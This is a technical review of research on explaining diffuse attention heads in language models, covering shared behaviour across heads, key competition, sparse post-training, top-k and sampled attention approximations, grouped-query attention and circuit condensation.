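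**Behaviour shared between heads.** Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces they extracted from a small model's attention layers usually span several heads. It is unclear how often heads in large models share a behaviour that none of them shows alone. Heads could share a lookup of a few positions as easily as an average over many. But if ten heads share an average over 1,000 tokens, each token contributes only about a ten-thousandth of the total through any one head, and almost any pruning threshold would remove that contribution.

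Finding better units than heads could in principle remove the first two obstacles, but Luger and colleagues point out that even the right unit might have a high rank, meaning that many directions determine where it attends. They think most units may have a rank between 2 and 6, a range researchers have some experience with, but that some may use nearly all of a head's dimensions.

The evidence for low rank comes mostly from narrow tasks. Lee and colleagues needed only one pair of directions to describe how a head selects fruits or animals from a list. The three dimensions in Chinchilla are weaker evidence, because the average keys for A, B, C and D can span at most three dimensions once one subtracts their common average, whatever the head does elsewhere. With 20 options, the same calculation could give as many as 19.

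High rank is also not always an obstacle to explaining a head. An induction head uses many directions to match many different words, but the description "find the token after an earlier copy of this one" covers them all. The answer-selection head has no similar one-sentence description.

Diffuse attention can make the QK circuit easier to explain, because a head that attends evenly to everything needs hardly any explanation of where it attends. The OV circuit can be harder, because the head's output can use every direction in it at once, whereas a head doing a lookup copies one token at a time.

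**Competition between keys.** The odd-one-out head attends to a foreign city partly because it suppresses the other cities, so explaining the foreign city's score alone can't fully explain the head's attention to it. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some heads use competition to implement priority rules, such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". They haven't looked for such rules, and studying one query and one key at a time couldn't have revealed them.

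Suppose A has a score of 12, B has 8, and all other tokens have 0.

| Length of text | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on B without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 98% | 2% | 97% |
| 10,000 tokens | 93% | 2% | 23% |

B's score is 8 in every case, so QK attribution would give the same explanation each time and miss the rule. In the longer text, the head's second choice also looks diffuse, because 77% of its attention goes to tokens that have no role in the rule.

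Competition between tokens for attention is probably hardest to handle when a head attends to a few dozen tokens, because a few changed scores can noticeably alter the weight on every other token. The other scores hardly matter when one key dominates, and changes in single scores mostly average out when there are hundreds of similar keys. This averaging is why Gibson could treat the softmax denominator as fixed in GPT-2's contextual heads.

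**Information on unrelated tokens.** Luger and colleagues found that the odd-one-out head attended to the unrelated word "a" because one earlier head had written Zambian features there. They could explain this because there was only one token to investigate. If a head attends to 300 tokens, each may contain information from somewhere else, and researchers might have to trace all 300.

Broad heads in early layers also make the problem more common in later heads. A head that averages the context writes something about the topic at every position, so a later head that seems to attend to filler words may be reading the topic from them. First-layer heads, such as the ones Gibson explained, don't have this problem.

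The 1986 cutoff doesn't fit any of these categories. Luger and colleagues had the right tokens and features and a cleanly separated behaviour, but their rule was still slightly wrong. They found the error by changing one number in a fixed prompt. An equivalent check for an averaging head would have to vary hundreds of tokens, alone and in combination, and most changes would have effects too small to notice.

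### The heads nobody has looked at

None of these studies chose a head because its attention was diffuse. Redwood's researchers looked for induction patterns, Lieberum and colleagues looked for direct effects on the answer, and Luger and colleagues started mainly from heads that earlier work had linked to a task. Lieberum and colleagues found some *uniform heads* in Chinchilla that attend about equally to all four answer letters, but they focused on the correct letter heads because those seemed central to the algorithm.

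Luger and colleagues say that heads that often attend over long distances have received less study than others. They particularly want to know how a system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, still guides a model's replies much later.

*Retrieval heads*, which fetch specific information from earlier in a text, are partly understood. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026) ranked these heads by task and removed the top ones. Removing the heads for one task also hurt performance on other tasks. Restoring the removed heads' normal outputs recovered between a substantial part and nearly all of the answer's lost log-probability, while restoring other heads did not. But the sets of heads that did the most damage in one model were poor predictors of the most damaging sets in another ($R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15). These experiments show that the heads carry the answer,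 but not how they find it. An explanation of one model's heads may also not apply to another's.

Broad heads have at least become easier to look for. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, now offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. A search for broad heads would need to rank heads by the effective number of positions they attend to, excluding the attention sink, and then sample ordinary positions as well as those with the strongest attention.

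## Can the problem be avoided by making attention sparse?

Researchers can also change the model to make its attention easier to describe. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* with two small transformers that add two-digit numbers. The standard one spreads information about each digit over all the token positions. The other learned the task with a penalty on attention connections, and its steps are easy to recognise. Each digit of the answer attends to the digits being added, and then to the carry if there is one. Both models get the sums right, so the task didn't require diffuse attention.

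### Training most of the connections away

Draye and colleagues then retrained existing language models to use fewer connections. They put a gate $g_{ij}$ on every pair of query and key positions:

$$g_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j)\bigr), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the product of query and key into the probability that the gate is 1, which keeps the connection. Otherwise the gate is 0 and the connection is removed. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss at a fixed target. The pressure towards sparsity grows while the loss is below the target and weakens when the loss is above it.

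| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, met to within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

A query in a 64-token text can attend to about 32 key positions on average. If the percentage refers to these query-key pairs, a GPT-2 head attends to a token from only about one query position in 14, and all 144 heads together attend to about ten tokens per query position.

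Circuits in the sparse models were much smaller. Draye and colleagues could account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than in the original models. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, 9 heads were enough in the sparse GPT-2, compared with 61 in the original. Attribution graphs also became easier to read. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", whereas the original model needed more than forty.

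The gates also removed most of the attention sinks. From the sixth layer on, the sparse GPT-2 gives almost no attention to the first token, presumably because an idle head can now close its gates.

### Where did the averaging go?

GPT-2's six contextual heads can't still be averaging heads in the sparse model. If they alone attended to every earlier token, they would use 6/144, or about 4%, of all the edges, which is nearly 20 times as many as the whole sparse model has. Yet making the model sparse raised the loss by only 0.02.

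Heads that spread their attention over many positions may matter little in texts of 64 tokens. Comparing the sparse GPT-2 with the original may also understate what the model lost by becoming sparse, because only the sparse version had 1.2 million further training steps. The original might have improved with the same extra training.

The sparse model could also compute the same average over several layers. Suppose a head in the first layer reads one position back, and heads in the next five layers read 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 positions back. If each head adds what it reads to what is already there, every position ends up with the sum of the last 64 tokens, although no head attends to more than one position. Each step would be easy to describe, but the model would still be averaging over 64 tokens.

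A closed gate also doesn't remove a token completely, because the softmax still runs over every key and the gate only deletes terms afterwards. GPT-2 divides the product of query and key by 8 before the softmax, but the gate uses the undivided product. If the product is 8 for one token and −8 for 63 others, the first token's gate is almost always open and the others are almost always closed, but the first token's attention weight is only 10%. With 127 others, it would be 5.5%. The head's output therefore comes almost entirely from one token, but its size depends on all of them. One could test whether the sparse models use this by fixing the softmax denominators at typical values and seeing whether the loss rises.

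In a preliminary test on longer texts, Draye and colleagues trained a sparse and a dense version of Llama 3.2 1B with 8,192 tokens of context. The two were about equally good at finding a hidden sentence (91.9% and 91.8%) and a hidden passkey (92.2% and 92.5%). But both tasks only require the model to look up one thing, so they barely test whether it can do without broad attention.

### What the top keys leave out

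Research on making models faster provides better evidence. To generate each new token, a model reads the stored keys and values of all the earlier ones, which is slow for long texts. Many methods therefore use *top-k attention*, which keeps only the $k$ keys with the highest scores and rescales their weights to sum to 1. In effect, this ablates a very large number of weakly attended tokens at once, and nobody has to guess in advance which ones belong together.

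Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, give an exact formula for the resulting error. If the kept keys hold a share $p$ of the weight, and $\bar v_{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ are the weighted averages of the kept and discarded vectors, then

$$h = p\,\bar v_{\text{kept}} + (1-p)\,\bar v_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h_{\text{top-}k} - h = (1-p)\,(\bar v_{\text{kept}} - \bar v_{\text{rest}}).$$

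Suppose the top 50 of 10,000 keys get 60% of the attention weight. The other 9,950 share the remaining 40%, an average of about 0.00004 each. Their total contribution depends on whether their values cancel or add up. The table below shows the head's output in one direction.

| Each of the top 50 writes | The other 9,950 write | Full output | Output with top 50 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
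| 1 | Half 1, half −1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Top-k attention is exact in the first row because the discarded tokens carry the same information as the kept ones. In the second row, the discarded tokens' values cancel, but their attention weight still shrinks the output, as an attention sink would, so removing them makes the output too large. In the last row, everything the head writes in this direction comes from the discarded tokens, so top-k attention loses all of it.

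If the 9,950 vectors instead point in unrelated directions, averaging shrinks their contribution to about 0.004. So the tail (the many keys with small weights) matters mainly if its tokens have something in common.

How much weight the tail receives seems to vary a lot. *Kascade* (2025) reports that the top 256 keys receive 95% of the weight in almost every layer and head. *MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) reports heads where even the top 20% of keys receive only 70–80%. Yang and Li show that a few bright spots in an attention plot can be misleading. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, very few weights stand out, but covering 90% of the weight still takes about 61% of the keys.

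### Which tasks survive

Models can answer many questions without the tail. In *Kascade*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used only the top 2.5% of keys and answered questions that combine several facts as well as it did with all the keys. Removing the tail can even help with lookups. Yang and Li analyse a simplified case in which one relevant token competes with many irrelevant ones. Once the relevant token is among the top $k$, discarding the rest removes noise and strengthens the signal. Attention is broad in this case because the lookup fails to stay sharp in a long text, and the model doesn't need the breadth.

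Sparse attention can work less well on tasks that draw on the whole text. When Chen and colleagues tested exact top-k attention, it still found hidden sentences but did much worse at listing the most common words in a text. Because they used exact top-k, a poor search for the top keys can't explain the results.

Their alternative is to sample keys at random in proportion to their attention weights and average the values. In the table above, the average from a sample of 50 would typically be off by 0.14 or less, whereas the average from the top 50 is off by 0.8 in the third row. Sampling errors also differ between heads and can partly cancel, while top-k attention makes the same kind of error every time. With ideal sampling, accuracy on the word tasks stayed high even when the model read only about 32 of 16,000 tokens. MagicPIG approximates this sampling without first calculating every score,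 and it beat exact top-k attention by up to 3% and 8% on the two word tasks.

This is probably the most useful result in the efficiency literature for circuit research. If a few randomly chosen tokens can replace thousands, the model can't depend on any particular one of them, at least in these tasks. It needs something close to their average. That fits the account of contextual heads as running averages, but these experiments change the whole model at once, so they can't show which heads do the averaging.

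In *vAttention*, Desai, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared using the top keys with using a random sample, within single heads on a text of 25,000 tokens. The top keys approximated attention better when it was sharp, and the random sample was better when attention had a long tail. The better approach could differ between heads for the same query, and between queries for the same head. Splitting the key budget evenly between the two worked best in all three cases they show. On a set of hard long-context tasks, their full method improved accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over a leading approximate top-k method.

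Two papers replace the tail with averages instead of sampling it. *OpenAttention* (2026) groups the discarded keys into clusters and keeps an average for each, weighted by the number of tokens in it. It reads only 1–3% of the stored keys and values. Yang and Li (2026) go further and keep a single summary of the tail for each set of stored keys and values. In seven of nine comparisons on long documents, their method ranked first or second among the compression methods they tested. So the tail can often be compressed into very few vectors, but researchers would still have to find out what those vectors represent.

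However, these methods often don't sparsify the broadest attention. *Kascade* always computes full attention in the first layer, where the weights are much flatter, and MagicPIG keeps it in the first layer and one middle layer. Their success so far doesn't show that diffuse attention can be removed from every layer.

Counting a few items may be a different problem from finding common words. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Gemma model on counting between 2 and 10 items hidden in a long text. In the heads that attended most broadly to these items, the effective number of attended items was about 80% of the total, though a high figure is partly to be expected because the selection favoured broad heads. Top-k attention could easily keep ten items. Steering the models' activations did not reliably raise or lower the answer in ten test prompts per model,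 so it is still unclear how the models turn this broad attention into a number.

Models can also adapt to losing the tail. Xiu, Tang and Rong (2025), in *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with top-k attention. The model then performed better with top-k attention, and its attention had lower entropy. Draye and colleagues' sparse models might therefore do better on tasks that involve counting and word frequencies than the top-k results suggest. A next step would be to test them on such tasks.

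### Does grouped-query attention help?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that ordinary models with *grouped-query attention* are already easy to analyse. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Most recent models use this or a similar design to save memory.

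Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many ablations it took to destroy 80% of the performance on each task.

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
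| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The factual recall figures are for facts that every model in the family knows. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text says eight ablations, not one.)

The difference is smaller than it looks because removing one KV head in Qwen affects the six or seven query heads that share it. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B can therefore disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 it takes to stop induction in Pythia-1.4B. On the indirect object task, one ablation disables six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with two in Pythia-1.4B. After this correction, only factual recall still looks clearly more concentrated in Qwen.

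Even there, the damage may not be evidence of a circuit for recalling facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive KV head is in the first layer for both factual recall and the indirect object task. If later layers depend on that head for basic information about the text, removing it would break almost any task. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. Ablating other KV heads in the first layer and measuring the loss on ordinary text would be more informative.

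Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. The factual prompts also had different formats. A fair test would compare matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

These numbers show how many heads a circuit uses, not how many positions those heads attend to. A circuit can depend on one head that attends to a thousand tokens. Attention is usually broadest in the first layer, so the most "concentrated" circuits in this study may depend on some of the model's most diffuse attention.

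### Does a sparse model explain the original?

A circuit found in a retrained model describes that model, not necessarily the original. Draye and colleagues say they want to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways, not to preserve the original circuit. On two tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. Individual connections matched far less. Only 5–10% of a sparse head's connections were among the strongest in the same head of the original model, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

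This comparison shows which parts the two models have in common, but not whether those parts do the same thing. Researchers could test that by using the sparse circuit to predict what the original model will do. If five heads carry "large" to "small" in the sparse GPT-2, patching those five heads in the original should have a similar effect. Researchers could also use a circuit to predict mistakes, as Gao and colleagues did for long lists with their bracket counter.

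*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is the closest thing to such a test, although it uses a different kind of sparsity. The method repeatedly cuts the least important connections between heads and MLPs, and trains a small add-on to the weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output. Across four tasks and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best method that doesn't change the weights.

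Several results suggest these circuits retain something of the original model. Senthil Kumar also searched for circuits in the unmodified models, and in the median case those circuits contained all of the small circuit's connections. Random sets of the same size shared only 8%. The small circuits gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. They also predicted its errors better than equally small circuits from the unmodified model in 10 of 11 cases, all on two of the four tasks.

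But an intervention on the indirect object task suggests that training also made the computation tidier. Senthil Kumar swapped the information that, according to Wang and colleagues, the model uses to determine which name to avoid. If their account is right, the swap should flip the answer. It did in 93% of cases in the small circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The small circuit therefore follows the account more closely than the unmodified model, which the account was written to explain. One possible reason is that the small circuit leaves out three of the eight known backup heads, which can compensate for such changes in the unmodified model.

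None of this tests diffuse attention. In Senthil Kumar's circuits, each head is a single part no matter how many tokens it attends to, and the tasks mostly involve looking up one name or word.

GPT-2's contextual heads would allow a more direct test, because Gibson had predicted what they contribute to particular neurons in the original model. Draye and colleagues started their sparse training from the same model's weights. One could therefore follow the spelling neuron through that training and check whether it still distinguishes British from American text as the gates close. If it does, tracing its new inputs would show whether the sparse model uses a few lookups instead of the average or computes the average in several steps.
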